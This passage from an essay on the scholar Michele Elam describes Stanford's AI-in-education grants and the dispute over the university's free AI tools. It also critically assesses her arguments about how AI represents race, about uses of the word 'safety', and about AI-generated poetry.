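In spring 2026 AIMES and the Stanford Accelerator for Learning, a center for research on education, offered $1 million in small grants for work on AI in teaching. Horii invited proposals from people who thought AI had no place in their classrooms. Elam wanted a "whole-of-Stanford approach" that included students, instructors and staff as well as experts, according to Stanford Report's *Stanford announces $1 million in seed grants* (2026). Of more than 60 applications for the course grants, 12 succeeded. Ariel Stilerman, who teaches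 premodern Japanese, had found that ordinary chatbots gave his students too much information, so he built a tutor that asks guiding questions instead of giving translations. Another group is writing reading guides for first-year courses to counter the temptation to read an AI summary instead of the book, according to Stanford Report's *Twelve seed grants awarded to explore AI in education* (2026).

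In November 2026 Stanford announced a $10 million program, ten times as large, with money from the provost. Starting in the winter quarter of 2027, departments can apply for up to $750,000 each to rethink an entire major, from introductory courses to final projects. They may also use the money to decide where to exclude AI and what students should be able to do without it.

In Stanford Report's *Stanford invests $10 million to rethink majors for the AI age* (2026), Elam says the grants are for asking what AI means for a field, including its norms, ethics and the design of its major. Only a department, not a single instructor banning chatbots from an essay assignment, can decide whether its graduates need to have written essays unaided. In Weiner's *$10 million grant set to aid curriculum changes amid AI rise* (2026), Elam says it would be "a mistake" to think the program mainly suited the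 sciences and engineering. She hopes faculty in less technical majors will use it to work out strong AI policies together, and she wants students to learn how to think about AI use "out there in the world", including in their future jobs.

### The dispute over free AI tools

While departments were considering how much AI to allow, faculty, students and staff already had free access to versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, through a university pilot that began on June 30, 2026 and runs through August 2027. Many of them had been buying the tools themselves, and university licenses would cost less and protect data better, according to Stanford University IT's *New AI Tools for Stanford Arrive June 30*. By late November, about 1,800 faculty members and 15,000 students had used the tools.

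Some professors object that the deals will make students more dependent on AI, Schmidt (2026) reported on December 3 in *Stanford cements deals with AI tools, sparking criticism*. Keith Winstein, a computer scientist, said it was more important for a university to pass on "the ability to discover and create new knowledge". Daniel Edelstein, who directs Stanford's program in civic and liberal education, replied in effect that anyone can get these tools, so the university had no reason to be "high and mighty" about providing better ones.

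The two men are closer in practice than this exchange suggests. Edelstein's program doesn't allow technology in class, because he wants students to "fall in love with reading again". Winstein is using one of the 12 course grants to build an AI assistant that will check the style and quality of students' code, which should give his course assistants more time to teach small groups. Using AI for grading is consistent with his worry about tools that do students' thinking for them.

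Schmidt doesn't quote Elam. The advisory committee Elam served on did favor giving everyone access to AI tools, so that students who couldn't afford them wouldn't be at a disadvantage. But it reported almost a year and a half before the pilot began, and a joint report by ten people is poor evidence of what any one of them thinks about contracts with particular companies.

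## What she argues about AI, race and the arts

Elam made her main argument about AI in *Signs Taken for Wonders*, published in spring 2022 in an issue of the journal *Daedalus* devoted to AI. She argues that programmers tend to code race as a fixed fact about the body, a habit that goes back to people who ranked races long before computers existed. She took her title from the critic Homi Bhabha, who wrote about the English book in colonial India as an emblem of authority that colonized people were supposed to find wondrous.

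### The dynamo and the world's fairs

Elam writes that "Adams's dynamo is our GPT-3", comparing the language model that OpenAI released in 2020 to the new electric generators that the historian Henry Adams saw at the Paris world's fair of 1900. Standing among the forty-foot machines, Adams felt them "as a moral force, much as the early Christians felt the Cross". He admired science, but he worried that people would start to worship machines and that technology would replace art as the measure of human achievement. His friend Langley, who toured the fair with him, ignored every exhibit that didn't show a new application of force, beginning with all of the art. GPT-3 is long obsolete, but the comparison would fit a stronger model even better.

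Elam points out that the fairs ranked peoples as well as machines. The 1893 Chicago fair had "ethnic villages", where visitors viewed people the organizers considered less advanced. The Paris fair had a display of African American achievement meant to counter such stereotypes. She thinks the organizers needed the villages because they defined progress partly by who supposedly lacked it. She calls the exhibitions "acts of racial formation", meaning that they helped create the racial categories they claimed to display.

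She sees "a direct line" from all this to current debates about AI, and insists that it is more than an analogy. This is the weakest step in the essay, because she shows that the fairs and the technology industry both treat progress as a single upward path but doesn't trace the connection through any particular people, methods or institutions. She is more convincing about skin-color charts. Anthropologists used von Luschan's chart to classify races in the first half of the twentieth century, and dermatologists still use the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into six types. Software designers now offer similar charts to their customers.

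### A menu for building faces

Elam's main example is Generated Photos, a website that sells portraits of people who don't exist. It advertises the faces as "infinitely diverse" and, because the buyer owes no royalties, "worry-free". The buyer chooses an age, hair length, eye color and emotion. When Elam wrote about the site, buyers picked a race from a drop-down list of Asian, African American, Black, Latino and European or white, and a skin color from a chart.

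The list offers "African American" and "Black" as two kinds of face. But a woman from Atlanta and a woman from Lagos may look very much alike. Only the first is African American, because of her connection to the history of the United States, which a picture of her face doesn't show. "Latino" is an even stranger entry, because Latin Americans have ancestors from several continents.

The color chart has a similar problem. In the twentieth century, some African American social institutions used a "paper bag test" to turn away people whose skin was darker than the bag. What counted as light depended on who was judging and what they were deciding. Elam also cites the psychologist Jennifer Eberhardt, who documents that police are more likely to think a suspect is holding a gun if they perceive him as dark. Buyers on Generated Photos can choose the shade of a face, but they can't choose how other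 people would treat someone of that shade, which on Elam's account is most of what race is.

Elam argues that Generated Photos sells companies the appearance of diversity and discourages them from thinking about equity. This is her reply to a possible objection that she asks too much of a stock-photo site, since a photograph only shows what people look like and a customer who wants a picture of a Black doctor has to be able to say so. In *Digital Griots, Wampum Codes, and Choreo-Robotics*, Elam (2024) recalled that she had earlier considered such services a form of "AI eugenics" (the word isn't in the online text of the 2022 essay) and now thought them subtler. Eugenicists ranked people, whereas Generated Photos treats all its faces as equal and presents the choice between them as personal taste, so a buyer who always picks light skin never has to ask why.

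This criticism is better than the first, and it also applies to the executive who marketed Elam's own face and wasn't ranking races either.

### People who don't fit the list

Software that needs one value for race has trouble with people who have two, or whose answer changes. Elam wrote about them in a chapter for the collection *Feminist AI*. In 2022 she listed the chapter as forthcoming under the title "Recoding Gender-Binaries and Color-Lines". In it she objects that engineers tend to treat racial and gender ambiguity as a technical matter of recording variation and managing uncertainty. In the notice for *How Does AI Do “Race”?*, a talk in Norway, she says that such people may even count as statistical "noise".

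Elam gives an example from medicine. Juan Banda, a researcher who combines patients' self-reported race with other medical information, told a Stanford seminar in 2022 that as much as 20 percent of the data may have to be thrown out. Elam says this is partly because people identify with several races, or with different ones at different times, and partly because of changes as they age. A system built on the remaining records would learn least about mixed-race patients, the group her second book was about.

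### Rashaad Newsome's *Being*

Elam uses the term "artist-technologist" for artists who build or adapt technology as part of their work. Her main example in the *Daedalus* essay is Rashaad Newsome, a visiting artist at Stanford's AI institute, who has made several versions of a talking machine called *Being*. The first, from 2019, was a chatbot that gave museum tours but would break off to tell visitors it was tired, according to Stanford HAI's *Artists' Perspective* (2021). The later *Being 2.0* is a humanoid figure that Newsome calls an "AI griot", after West African storytellers. Its gestures come from vogue, a dance form of Black queer culture, and for the project Newsome drew on writers including bell hooks and James Baldwin.

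The word "robot" comes from a Czech word for compulsory service. Newsome connects this with slavery, since owners expected both slaves and robots to obey and keep out of the way. The robot museum guide's complaints of fatigue are funny at first, but less so once a visitor remembers that enslaved people had no right to complain. Elam calls the machine intentionally "uppity", a word that white Americans used for Black people who didn't defer to them.

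*Being* differs from the menu because an audience meets its Blackness in its speech, movement and refusal to serve, which no single facial feature could convey. But Newsome designed that refusal, so the machine is still doing what he wants. It is also one artwork, made slowly by someone who knew exactly what he wanted to say. A bank couldn't use it to find out whether its software turns down Black applicants too often.

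### What a technical fix can and can't do

Elam argues that the difficulty of representing race in AI is "not something technological advances in any near or far future could solve". She thinks the problems are cultural and political, and that neither more accurate face recognition nor a longer list of categories would help. She put it more softly to Morrison, who reports her view that this "isn't just a technical hurdle".

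The claim is persuasive if it is about what race means. Whether two people count as the same race depends on things outside the picture, and a longer menu won't change that. Klein, Martin and colleagues (2025) come to a similar view in *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research*, without citing her. They argue that no dataset can be representative and that bias comes from unequal power, so nobody can clean it out of the data. They still call the usual repairs necessary, and they propose that engineers describe whose perspective a dataset contains.

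Unequal treatment is a different problem, and engineers can do more about it. Elam cites a Bloomberg investigation in which reporters had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rank résumés under names associated with different groups and found racial bias. They could only find it by first sorting the names into racial groups. In 2025 Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks ran hiring tests on newer models for *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. Once they added realistic details about the employer, the models favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men, with differences in interview rates of up to 12 percent. The earlier finding gave no reason to expect bias in that direction. When Karvonen and Marks edited the internal signals that corresponded to race and gender in the open models, the gap fell below 2.5 percent.

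That technical advance solved part of a racial problem, at least in a test, without needing to settle what race is. An auditor who puts a name typical of Black Americans on a résumé is using the name as a recruiter would, as a sign that other people read, and makes no claim about anybody's body. This is compatible with racial formation.

Elam allows for this in a footnote, where she accepts that the United States collects racial data in the census to distribute resources and track civil rights violations, on the understanding that the categories capture broad trends and not inherent types. She adds that efforts to collect citizenship status show how easily a government could misuse this kind of data collection. In 2024 she expanded the footnote into a rule, which is to ask what use a racial category has in a given setting. She would rather her students asked that than treated the census as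 a place to express themselves, as they sometimes do when they want to write "human" instead of checking a box. An audit for discrimination is acceptable under this rule, but Ethnicity Estimate, an app feature that claims to read percentages of ancestry from a face, is not. The rule is sensible and more modest than the sentence about the near and far future.

### "Safety"

Elam objects to how the technology industry talks about safety. In the *Daedalus* essay, she writes that the word usually means "minimization of harm or death" and calls this "a low bar indeed". She worries that companies treat fairness as one more safety question and so never get to justice or power. For example, a reviewer looking only for injuries might well approve Generated Photos, because it is hard to name a person whom any one of its portraits has injured. The talk notice includes a related complaint about the word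 "risk", which in her account companies use mostly for lawsuits and damage to their reputation.

Other people use "safety" to mean preventing catastrophe, such as an AI system escaping human control or helping someone kill large numbers of people. Elam's complaint mostly doesn't apply to them. They could agree that keeping everyone alive is a low bar while arguing that developers may fail to clear it, and they don't usually mean a company's legal exposure. Her question about power is still relevant, because someone has to decide how much danger the public should accept, and at present that is largely the companies building the systems.

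Elam doesn't discuss catastrophic risk in the *Daedalus* essay, and she doesn't seem to have addressed it directly elsewhere. The summary of her 2024 essay mentions effective altruism, a movement that has paid for much of the work on such risks, but only as a way of measuring social impact. In a short 2023 piece, she did say that the "most pressing concern" for national security was that generative AI might exploit the power of stories and images over what citizens believe.

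### Who should learn from whom

The scholars Luke Stark and Kate Crawford argued in 2019 that artists belong at the center of debates about the ethics of data, and thought that a lack of technical literacy was holding those debates back. Elam agrees about the role of artists but resists the point about technical literacy. She says more education is usually good, but she would welcome "the equivalent suggestion" that engineers study the arts, including feminist and disability approaches to AI. Without that, she argues, the demand for training becomes "a kind of subtle gatekeeping" that treats artists as having the spare time to learn another field and technologists as too busy doing important work.

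The observation about time is shrewd, and the courses and salons she set up at Stanford tried to make the learning go both ways. But she somewhat overstates the position she is answering. In one of the passages she quotes, Stark and Crawford make the reasonable request that *art critics* learn more about how data art works if they are going to judge it.

*American Literature* published Elam's essay on poetry and AI in a special issue whose editors, Raley and Rhee, agreed with Stark and Crawford on this. In their introduction, *Critical AI* (2023), they called for critics to have historical and social knowledge as well as technical literacy, including familiarity with function calls and code repositories.

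Elam's work gives some support to both sides. She thanks two Stanford colleagues, Chris Manning and Surya Ganguli, for conversations about language processing, which led to a useful footnote. In it she explains that when she says race depends on context, she means a social situation, whereas in language processing the word usually means the other words in the sentence. But in 2024 she wrote that AI tends to see race as "what is called a token". In a language model, a token is a piece of text, often only a cluster of letters, and has nothing in particular to do with race.

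The slip matters a little, because her argument applies better to a drop-down list of races than to a chatbot. Someone at Generated Photos had to type out that list, whereas a language model picks up racial associations with names, dialects and neighborhoods from what people have written. The model has therefore absorbed much of the social process that Elam says is missing from the drop-down list, along with the prejudice in it. She does allow for "statistically inferred" categories, but they call for a different criticism from the one she makes of the list.

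### Poetry and GPT-3

Elam published two pieces in 2023 under the title "Poetry Will Not Optimize". The shorter one appeared in March in *Generative AI*, a collection of views by Stanford HAI's faculty. She was answering people such as Emad Mostaque, who had said that AI would relieve a "creatively constipated" world. Elam replied that nobody has ever agreed on what creativity is, so there was "more than a whiff of hubris" in offering to speed it up. Her students had put a passage from Toni Morrison's *Beloved* into Grammarly, a program that corrects writing, and its corrections would have turned Morrison's prose into standard English. Elam ended by asking whether generative AI could live up to the highest human achievements in the arts, and answered, "Maybe. Maybe not. Definitely not yet."

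The longer essay came out in *American Literature* that June. Its main example is a text that GPT-3 produced from Maya Angelou's "Still I Rise", a poem in which a Black woman answers the people who have lied about her and her ancestors. Elam finds that GPT-3's version loses the poem's sense. She blames "algorithmic ahistoricity", her term for how a model treats its training data as if they came from no particular time, even though the data may include dates. A program can reuse Angelou's refrain as general encouragement, without reference to who is rising or from what. Elam says the real trouble is that text like this makes it harder for people to name what has happened to them, not that GPT-3 has technical shortcomings or fails to reach some literary standard.

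These examples are now dated. Grammarly corrected Morrison's sentences because it enforced one standard of English, and a better program could leave them alone. "Definitely not yet" was a judgment about the spring of 2023. In 2024, *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* still found that poems by OpenAI's models were more uniform than those of human poets, though it noted that different prompts would have produced more interesting work.

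In a much-discussed 2024 study, people couldn't tell AI poems from human ones and rated the AI poems higher. *Technologies of Literature* dismisses the result as "trivial at best" because the participants read little poetry and liked the poems that were easiest to follow. But *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) reports that Czech readers also guessed the authorship of poems at about chance level, and that knowing more about literature didn't help them. They rated poems lower when they believed a program had written them, even though the AI poems were rated at least as highly as the human ones on average.

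So the argument that AI poems are recognizably worse no longer holds up well. Elam's point about process holds up better, because it doesn't depend on the quality of the output. She told Morrison that for many artists the meaning of a work lies partly in the care and time it takes, so a tool that removes the effort removes some of what they wanted to make. The Czech readers' ratings give this some support, since the readers evidently cared where a poem came from, though they may simply have been prejudiced against machines. Her point about history holds up in part. A current model can explain what Angelou was responding to, but a reader who asks for an uplifting poem in Angelou's style may still get one that leaves the history out.

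In *Generative Theories, Pretrained Responses* (2024), Perlow criticizes humanities scholars who insist that machine-written verse lacks some essential quality. He calls this reflex defensive and wants critics to say what makes a poem good without falling back on old ideas about the human and the authentic. He doesn't name Elam, but her "definitely not yet" is the kind of remark he has in mind. She had sounded much more like him earlier, at a Stanford conference in 2021. She said there that AI could "unmake poetry as a special mark of humanity", and she thought this would take some pressure off people who write and read it.

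Elam and Perlow disagree more about ownership. Elam lists the lack of credit and payment for artists among the harms of generative AI. Perlow thinks left-wing critics of AI have become copyright conservatives, and asks how training a model differs in principle from reading books in a library and leaving with what one has learned. The comparison works well for books but less well for faces, which people don't publish for others to learn from.

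She has also been working on a book. Stanford pages have called *Race Making in the Age of AI* both a book and a project. The notice for the Norwegian talk calls it *Making Race in the Age of AI*, her "most recent book project". No publisher appears to have listed it under either title, so it is probably still unpublished.
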